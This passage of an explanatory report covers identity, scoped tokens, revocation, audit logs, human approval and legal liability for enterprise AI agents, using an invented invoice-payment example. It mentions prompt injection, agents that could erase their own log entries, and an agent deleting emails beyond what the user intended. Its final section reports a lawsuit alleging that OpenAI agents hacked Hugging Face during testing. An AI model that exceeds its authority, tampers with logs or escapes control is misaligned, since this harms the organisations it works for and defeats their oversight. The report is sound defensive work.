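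Alternatively, the company can give the agent its own identifier and credentials and link them to the person or system it works for. The log can then show that the invoice agent made a payment on the clerk's behalf. The company can also give the agent less access than the clerk has, and remove that access without disrupting the clerk's work. According to NIST, companies and identity vendors agree on this approach.

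It is less clear what counts as one agent. At the end of the month, the company might run three copies of the invoice agent at once. If an attacker takes over one copy, the company will want to cut off only that one, but if the software has a flaw, it will want to cut off all three. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's 127th meeting discussed how loosely existing standards separate the identity of software from that of a running copy. OpenAI recommends treating an agent's identity as several linked facts: a list of its software components, an identifier for the running copy, another for the task, and often others for the client and session.

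Consumers' agents are harder to deal with because a shop has no control over the agents its customers use. If a customer shares a password with an agent, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at agent credentials that would link to users' identities, but NIST describes this work as early-stage.

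### Three ways to limit access

Role-based access attaches permissions to an ongoing role. An administrator lists what an accounts-payable agent may do, and every agent in that role gets all of those permissions. Attribute-based access depends on whether the properties of the agent, the data and the circumstances satisfy a rule. Task-scoped access covers one request and expires when that request ends.

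| Model | Example for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Accounts-payable agents may submit payments | Small tasks get the access that the largest task needs |
| Attribute-based | The agent may pay suppliers marked "approved" for open orders under £1,000 | The attributes have to be accurate and current |
| Task-scoped | The agent may pay £480 to account 20417733 within ten minutes | Somebody or something has to work out what each task needs |

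A company can combine all three. The role sets the outer limit, attributes narrow it as circumstances change, and the task narrows it further. If the finance director decides to withhold payment over damaged goods, someone would have to set an attribute such as "on hold" in the supplier's record, which would then stop the payment without a change to the agent's role.

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest Next Generation Access Control, a standard for attribute-based rules. It represents users, objects, attributes and policies as one connected graph, and events can trigger changes to the policies. They also ask how a company can apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what actions its work will require. Developers can list in advance what conventional software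 needs because they chose the steps it follows, but halfway through a task the invoice agent may need a delivery note from a system nobody had thought of.

### One payment, from approval to expiry

The following example combines the designs of OpenAI and Kasselman and colleagues, with invented names, times and limits.

Before the agent runs, the finance director approves its role. The approval record lists the agent's purpose (paying routine supplier invoices), its limits (approved suppliers only, a matching order, no more than £1,000), the systems it may use, and a responsible owner. An administrator registers the agent under its own identifier and sets the payment system's rules to match. The later steps only apply this decision, so a mistake in it will affect every payment.

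When the agent starts, a provisioning service checks that it is the approved software on the expected machine. If so, the service issues a short-lived credential that ties the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key. The service can repeat the check at each renewal. The harness holds the credential, and the IETF draft forbids giving the model access to it, so hostile text cannot make the model reveal it. Hostile text could still make the model propose a payment that the harness then submits with a valid credential.

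At 9:30, an employee signs in and asks the agent to process the stationery supplier's invoice. The company's identity system creates a task token, a record that ties the task to the employee and to the running copy of the agent. The token can also state the task's purpose and scope.

When the agent reaches the payment step, the harness exchanges the task token for a narrower credential from an authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens. A simplified version might contain:

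```
client_id: invoice-agent
sub:       employee-3107
aud:       payment-system
scope:     submit_payment
details:   account 20417733, maximum £480
exp:       09:40
```

The first two lines identify the agent and the person it is acting for. "Aud", short for audience, names the only system that should accept the token, and "exp" gives its expiry time. The scope specifies the kind of action, while the details narrow it to one account and amount. Older access tokens often had only a broad scope, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows finer limits like these.

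Like a guardrail, the authorisation server has to take the account number from the vendor records and not from the agent's request.

The payment system checks that the token is genuine, current and intended for that system. It then compares the requested payment with the token's limits and applies its own rules, such as not paying the same invoice twice. If the payment system consists of several programs, passing the token between them creates more chances for it to leak, for instance into a log file. The system can instead exchange it for a transaction token that covers only this payment. Someone who finds the transaction token in a log cannot use it to raise the amount or start a different payment.

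Some payments will need a person's approval. Under the IETF draft, the authorisation server has to issue a grant that reflects this approval, for example after sending a request to a manager's phone. A click on "allow" in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorisation. With only that click, the payment system would have to rely on the agent's report that someone had agreed. NIST warns that too many approval requests lead people to approve them without thinking, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands.

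The access token expires at 9:40, and the task token should expire when the task ends. A thief who copies a ten-minute token at a random moment has five minutes on average to use it, but a copied API key may work until somebody notices and replaces it. Companies can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless without it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

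### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

Suppose the security team notices at 9:32 that the agent is behaving strangely and shuts it down. Its token remains valid for another eight minutes, and any other program that holds the token may still be able to use it. If the team revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent can continue work already under way and use any other credentials it has. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, and advises companies to be ready to do both.

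Neither of these withdraws the role. If the finance director's approval is still on file, the next employee who starts a task will get a new token.

| What the company does | What this ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the running task | The agent's own steps | Use of issued tokens, and work passed to other programs |
| Stops issuing tokens | New access | Use of tokens that have not expired |
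| Revokes issued tokens | Access at systems that apply the revocation | Payments already accepted, and use of other credentials |
| Withdraws the role | Approval for future tasks | Current tasks and tokens, unless staff end them too |

Revocation can be slow to take effect because of how systems check tokens. A payment system can verify some tokens itself from the issuer's signature, which is fast but does not show whether the issuer has since revoked the token. Checking each token with the authorisation server catches revocations, but adds a step to every payment and makes the payment system depend on the server being available.

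A third method is to send out alerts. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a standard called the Shared Signals Framework, which lets one system notify others that a session has ended or a risk has increased. Their draft requires systems that receive such a notice to enforce it without undue delay and to stop using stored decisions that are no longer valid. It also presents short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Waiting for a ten-minute token to expire may be good enough if the agent only reads purchase orders, but it is a poor choice if the agent could submit hundreds of payments in that time.

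OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue. For example, a company might remove an invoice agent's access to payments but let it keep matching invoices to orders. Its team then has to verify that work passed to other systems has stopped.

### What the existing standards contribute

Three established standards cover different parts of this process. OpenID Connect covers sign-in. When the employee logs on, the company's identity provider issues a token that other systems can rely on to confirm who the employee is.

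SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives identities to running software. It issues the invoice agent an identifier that combines the company's trust domain (the part of its systems under one authority) with a path. The agent also receives a short-lived credential to prove that the identifier is its own. Booth and colleagues also list SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE and checks programs before issuing their identities.

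OAuth 2.0 lets the employee delegate limited access to a system to the agent without handing over a password. The authorisation server asks the employee to approve the access, where approval is needed, and then issues a token with those limits. The Model Context Protocol already uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents' access. A fourth standard, SCIM, can create, update and remove an agent's accounts across many systems, which helps when the company retires an agent.

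OAuth can record that the employee approved the access, but not whether the employee was entitled to.

### The IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, describe how to combine existing standards for AI agents, without proposing new protocols. They treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software. Their model is a stack with an identifier at the bottom, followed by credentials, the process that issues them, authentication and authorisation, with monitoring, policy and compliance above. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so a careful payment policy gives little protection if any program on the network can impersonate the invoice agent.

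The draft requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier. It also requires tamper-evident logs that record the agent, the user it was acting for, the action requested and the decision.

Kasselman and colleagues' draft reached version 03, the last under its original name, on 6 July 2026. The IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September had replaced it with a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group will develop the proposal further, so its requirements may change. It is not yet an IETF standard, and a company that buys a product "based on the IETF draft" should ask which version the vendor means.

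### The US standards work

NIST has run two consultations that are easy to confuse. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked about agent security in general. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues and asked for comments on identity and authorisation.

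*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) reports that commenters in the security consultation widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that concern about these threats is holding back adoption. They also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

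The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, did its own survey of more than 80 responses to the same request (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). The most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Many respondents wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities and limited access, with revocation at machine speed. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

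Respondents disagree over how to design such identities. The domain registrar GoDaddy, for example, wants to tie agents' names to internet domains, while other firms promote their own approaches. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, called identity infrastructure "a critical and underexamined dimension" of agent security in its response (2026). It may well be right, but it has an interest in the answer, as do many other respondents. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses will become the default that every other firm has to build its products around. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance, and one that represents app developers warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small companies.

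The identity paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk in November. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of those comments on a new online resource hub. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use instead of AI, as in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). NCCoE now takes feedback on a rolling basis instead of setting deadlines.

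NIST's August article, which drew on the same comments, reports broad support for separate agent identities but no settled view on how companies should deploy agents. Many people in the field still regard human approval as a fundamental control, but NIST cautions against relying on it too heavily. The second article in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The centre plans to demonstrate agent identity with commercial products, but its page still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments". The first phase would cover only agents inside organisations, not external agents from untrusted sources.

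### When a new tool enlarges the role

OpenAI advises companies to treat every new tool as a grant of capability. Suppose the invoice agent has worked well for three months, and an employee asks to connect it to the company's messaging service to chase late delivery notes. The agent can already read vendor records, so the connection would let it send them to anyone the messaging service can reach.

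An organisation can keep a register of approved tools, connectors and skills that lists each one's owner, its expected effects and the agents allowed to use it. A gateway can then refuse calls to anything that isn't on the register, even if the agent has discovered it. The person reviewing a tool should see what it would do, which data it would affect and where it could send that data, because they can't tell any of this from a familiar product name.

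Reviewing combinations of tools takes much more work. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to review, so the invoice agent's original four tools make six pairs, while twelve tools would make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. A company cannot study all of these in detail, but it can start with pairs in which one tool reads sensitive data and the other sends data out.

Reviewers who approve each tool separately can lose track of the role as a whole. After five reasonable additions, an agent that paid routine invoices may also negotiate delivery dates and update supplier records, though nobody approved the combined role. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones and wants a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data or autonomy. If the messaging connection expired after a month, someone would have to request it again and explain why. That request should probably go to the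 role's owner, who can compare the agent's current work with the role the finance director approved.

### Authority passed to a sub-agent

An agent can start another agent to do part of its work. The invoice agent might create a sub-agent to read a long supply contract and find the agreed price. The sub-agent needs access only to that contract and has no reason to make payments. If the invoice agent hands over its own token, the sub-agent can also make payments, and the log records its actions as the invoice agent's.

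The sub-agent should instead receive a narrower token of its own. OAuth has a procedure for exchanging one token for another, and NIST notes that the developers of transaction tokens are working on ways to reduce authority at each handover. It is still unsettled what the service at the end of the chain needs to know. The token in the payment example identifies one agent and one employee, but this chain has two agents, and a longer one might pass through several companies. The IETF draft proposes that one company's authorisation server accept a grant based on a token from another company's server. This works only if the two companies have agreed to trust each other's servers.

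Recording the whole chain also puts privacy at risk. Flanagan gives the example of someone asking an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget, and allows for a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Each service in the chain needs only part of that information, but if they all record the same identifier, somebody could combine the parts. The draft recommends sharing as little personal information as possible in tokens, which is in tension with its aim of letting operators reconstruct everything an agent did.

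A sub-agent may also need more access than it was given. SpruceID, an identity company, suggests sending requests for more access to a human or another authorised agent, in a form that makes sense without the surrounding conversation. Using an agent as the approver would interrupt people less often, but somebody with authority must first allow that agent to grant access. Without a fixed limit on what each agent can grant, agents could approve one another's requests until a sub-agent had access that no person would have agreed to.

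### Permissions checked once and then reused

The customer-support agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario keeps relying on approvals from when it started up. Short-lived tokens could help with such an agent, but only if the server that renews them checks each time whether the approvals are still justified. If the server only confirms that someone approved the agent in March, it will issue a new token every ten minutes based on that old decision.

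Alerts between systems partly close this gap, because a security tool that detects a compromised component can signal the payment system to refuse the agent's requests. But a finance director's decision to hold back a payment is not a security event, so it would not trigger an alert.

The agent's circumstances can also change during a task. A reader commenting on NIST's article observed that an agent may switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route to its goal. Even if every identity in the chain is known and every permission is valid, the company may be unable to tell whether the work is still what someone approved. Asking a person to approve every change would bring back the problem of careless approvals. A company can require new checks only for steps with serious effects, such as payments, but it has to identify those steps in advance.

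### Tokens that express access without purpose

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues use "mission" for the task or objective an agent receives, typically in ordinary language. A planning step then has to translate "process this morning's invoice" into a list of systems, actions and limits. They assume that this happens before the agent asks for access, and leave the method out of scope. Every later step depends on that translation, so if the planning step decides that processing an invoice includes renewing the document-signing subscription, the authorisation server may issue a valid token for the renewal.

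The payment system would have difficulty detecting this, because a token for the renewal could have the same agent, employee, audience and scope as one for a routine bill, and differ only in the account and the amount. One open question in the concept paper by Booth and colleagues is how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

A company could add a purpose field to the token, with a value such as "routine invoice", and have the payment system compare it with something the agent did not write, such as a purchase order that an employee raised earlier. Without that comparison, a label supplied by the agent shows only how the agent describes its own action, and the agent believed the renewal was part of its job. The comparison would still not stop a renewal if the employee who raised the order lacked the authority to sign the contract.

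## Who answers for what an agent does?

Suppose the stationery supplier's invoice carries a fraudster's account number. A guardrail holds the £480 payment because the account is not in the vendor records, and asks the employee who started the task whether to go ahead. The employee clicks "allow" and the money is gone. Five parties each controlled something that could have prevented this:

| Party | What it controls | How it could have prevented the loss |
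|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its training | Train the model to query changed bank details |
| Harness maker | The approval window and the log | Show the new account number beside the one on file |
| Tool author | The payment tool | Let customers restrict payments to a fixed list of accounts |
| Company | Access, rules and the agent's role | Send unfamiliar accounts to a finance manager, or forbid them |
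| Employee | The request and the click | Phone the supplier before approving |

Each of them also has a fair excuse. For example, the model provider cannot see the company's vendor records, and the employee may not have known that the account number had changed.

Conventional payment software has several makers too, but an investigator can usually trace a wrong payment to a faulty setting or line of code. With an agent, the investigator may not even be able to reproduce the mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs.

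Sometimes an agent causes harm without any fault to trace. In a submission to NIST in March, Anthropic (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Nobody attacked the agent, and it stayed within its permissions. The US government's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events "without lawful authority", and Anthropic says the agent arguably had that authority because the user had granted it access. A company that uses the same definition might not investigate. This gap in the definition is real, although Anthropic sells agents and a category of harm in which nothing malfunctioned is convenient for it.

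### OpenAI's division of duties

Responsibility can mean having to do a job, such as protecting a password, or having to pay when someone does the job badly. In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI mostly divides up the jobs. It distinguishes agents that a company runs on its own infrastructure from agents that a provider runs for it:

| Duty | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
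| Operate the model service | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the harness and the machines it runs on | Company | Mostly the provider |
| Protect stored credentials | Company | Provider, if its platform stores them |
| Choose the agent's users, data and applications | Company | Company |
| Decide what authority it has and what needs approval | Company | Company |

In many deployments, the provider runs some parts and the company runs others. For example, a provider might run the invoice agent's harness while the connector to the payment system runs on the company's own server. OpenAI considers the connector the company's responsibility even when a remote agent calls it.

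Much of this is sensible, because only the company knows which suppliers it trusts and who may approve a payment. But OpenAI sells both models and agent platforms, so it benefits when duties fall to the customer. Its guide also states that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome", with no exception for agents that the provider runs. The customer of such an agent may be unable to examine its model or harness. OpenAI acknowledges that customers may not be able to see into parts of the system, and advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can give them.

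The guide doesn't cover who would bear the loss if, for example, the provider's platform leaked a credential. Contracts and the law decide that, so before buying, a company should agree with the provider on who bears such losses, which logs the provider must hand over after an incident, and how quickly.

Dividing responsibility between platform and customer also leaves out the people who write tools and skills. The invoice-match skill may have been written by a stranger with a username on a public registry. OpenAI prefers organisation-owned skills to uncurated downloads. In practice, a company that installs a stranger's skill should expect to answer for it.

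### Logs that hide the cause

The agencies' May 2026 guidance lists accountability as a separate risk. In their example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records. One plans the work, another retrieves the data and a third acts, each with a limited view, and the result is wrong. Because the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque, the organisation struggles to identify which component or design choice caused the error, or to show that it followed the rules.

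More logging doesn't necessarily solve this. Agents produce long records full of repeated context, which can make the important entry hard to find. Their tools may also act outside the system that keeps the log, and an agent can start secondary tasks and sub-agents that its operators never see.

Even a complete log can be misleading. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker's actions look legitimate because a trusted agent carried them out. Anthropic describes a similar problem with its coding agent. When the main agent hands work to a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the sub-agent does appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover, while it can still see that the main agent chose the task. An auditor who had only the sub-agent's log would see a request and its completion, but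 couldn't tell that no user had asked for the work.

The agencies recommend a single log for all exchanges between agents and several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. They also want agents to run where they cannot write to the logs, since an agent with write access, or an attacker who controls it, could remove the relevant entries.

### What a useful record contains

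OpenAI's test for a record is whether it answers an executive's question: "under whose authority did the agent perform this work?" At a minimum, it wants companies to record who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the effect. For the £480 payment, with invented details, the record might read:

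| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who started the task? | Employee 3107, at 9:30: "process this morning's invoice" |
| Which agent acted? | invoice-agent, second running copy, with its model and skill versions |
| Under what authority? | Role approved by the finance director: accounts on file only, up to £1,000 |
| What was the payment based on? | A matching purchase order, and an account number from the supplier's email |
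| What did the controls and people decide? | Guardrail held the payment at 9:33; employee 3107 approved it at 9:34 |
| What changed? | £480 left the company's account, with the bank's reference number |

This record shows two mistakes that a list of payments would not show, and the company now knows whom to ask about each. First, the finance director had allowed payments only to accounts on file, so the employee approved something outside the agent's role. Second, someone had configured the guardrail to accept an exception from the same person who started the task.

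No single system holds all of these facts. OpenAI suggests combining gateway records, which show what the agent attempted and with what authority, with records from the device and the harness. The harness's records can help explain why the agent acted. The combined record should also separate blocked attempts from actions that took effect, because a blocked attempt may need only a new rule, while a completed action may require further steps, such as calling the bank.

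Keeping every email and prompt would make the record more complete but also create a new store of private data. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions, and limiting how much of the content is kept. For the invoice, a fingerprint of the email and its location in the mailbox would often be enough, provided the company doesn't delete the original.

### When is an approval a decision?

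The usual remedy is to have a person approve important actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this for high-impact actions, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. An approval also puts a person's name in the record, but it does not show whether that person actually made a decision.

Like NIST, Anthropic warns in its submission that frequent approval requests lead users to approve carelessly, which it calls "consent fatigue". It reports that experienced users of Claude Code let actions run without individual approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic concludes that oversight has shifted rather than decreased. That is plausible for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but less reassuring for payments, because the user may interrupt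 the agent only after the money has left.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic also reports in the same article that users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some users who reject a plan probably just want a better one, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. It does show that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

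About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule by June 2026 that let some system commands run without asking for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports similar habits among software practitioners. Of the 107 people who answered its survey questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These are self-reports, so actual habits may be worse.

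Even a user who reads approval requests carefully can't judge them without the right information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31, the request did not make the consequences clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

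Yan's experiment with a simulated day of errands suggests that people do consider what a request describes. Among participants who had to approve every action, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is long enough to notice an odd request but not to investigate it. All three groups reported feeling in control, including the one that let most of the unrequested actions through, so a company can't rely on its staff's confidence to show that approval works.

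A request to approve the £480 payment might show only the name of the payment tool, an account number and a sum. An employee who sees 200 requests like this a day will probably click "allow". The request could instead show that the account differs from the one on file, that the new number came from an email, and that nobody has confirmed it by phone. A finance manager who sees two of these a day, and is allowed to refuse them without justifying the delay, can make a real decision.

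This need not take more time. At eight seconds each, 200 approvals take about 27 minutes. If the company let fixed rules handle the routine payments, that time would cover four phone calls to suppliers, each almost seven minutes long.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that approval is one step in a governance system and cannot replace it. A policy still has to determine when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what the answer permits. They also identify failures that a better approval window would not fix. The agent may already have broken a rule before it asks, for instance by reading a confidential file. An attacker could also lead the agent to the request through steps that each look harmless, so the reviewer sees only a reasonable last step.

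Systems can also easily read too much into one approval, an error that caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in its automated check. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that systems avoid treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may only be approving out of tiredness. It also suggests letting users distinguish "not this action" from "not this approach". If the finance manager rejects a payment to the new account, the agent should not then propose a smaller payment to the same account.

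A company could let a model approve actions instead of a person. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with its automated check. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode. Anthropic also concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Automated approval also changes who is responsible. When a model approves a payment, whoever decided to let it approve payments answers for that payment.

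### What European law requires

Unlike the recommendations so far, the European Union's NIS2 Directive is binding, through the national laws that implement it. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure, so whether it applies to the company with the invoice agent depends on what that company does.

Article 20 requires an organisation's management body, such as its board, to approve its cybersecurity risk-management measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable if the organisation breaches Article 21. Board members must also take cybersecurity training.

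Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. Its minimum list includes incident handling, the security of relationships with direct suppliers, ways to assess whether the measures work, and access control policies. Neither article mentions AI agents, but access control plainly covers an agent that can reach the payment system, and supplier security covers the firm that provides the agent's accounting server.

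The board could approve a policy that says who may give an agent a role, how the company records that decision and when someone must review it. It doesn't have to approve each agent. Its liability under Article 20 concerns a failure to meet Article 21, so a wrong payment would not automatically make it liable. But if a clerk could connect an agent to the payment system without anyone noticing, the board would struggle to argue that its access controls were adequate.

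The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state and places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Most of the relevant duties concern "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications but not paying invoices, so the CV-scoring system in David C's example of prompt injection would normally count as high-risk.

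Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor it, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it appears to present a serious risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise

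Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that this oversight can work. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Having a recruiter click "accept" on every ranking, with no power to change one, would fit these requirements poorly, even though a person had approved each result.

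The Act also draws the line between provider and deployer differently from OpenAI. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system to a high-risk one legally becomes its provider, with heavier duties. A company that used its office agent to screen job applications could therefore become a provider without writing any software. The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of its tools and components, covering the information and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are largely exempt, which would probably include many people who write public skills.

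Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, said these duties would apply from August 2026, the date in the Act as adopted. But in November 2025 the European Commission had already proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. A company should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

### Guidance that companies may choose to follow

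In their guidance, the agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and to clearly assign responsibility for errors. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that it is not legal advice.

NIST's planned control overlays are also guidance. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular use. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI systems, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, but a private company generally adopts it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

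Overlays could still settle practical details that the law leaves open. The catalogue's existing control on audit records requires the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. It does not specifically require a record of who authorised the work. An overlay for agents could add that entry, which exposed both mistakes in the £480 record.

### California's suit against OpenAI

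A pending case may show how far existing law applies when an AI developer's safeguards are inadequate. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. The state's central allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

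OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

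California relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not a law about agents. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. These are allegations, and the court has not yet decided whether the laws apply this way.

OpenAI both built the models and ran the agents, so the court does not have to divide responsibility between a provider and its customer. Under OpenAI's own guide, the organisation that deployed the agents answers for the outcome, and here that was OpenAI. A ruling for California would press developers to contain their own tests, but it would not settle how a model provider, a harness maker, a tool author, a company and an employee who clicked "allow" should share the £480 loss.
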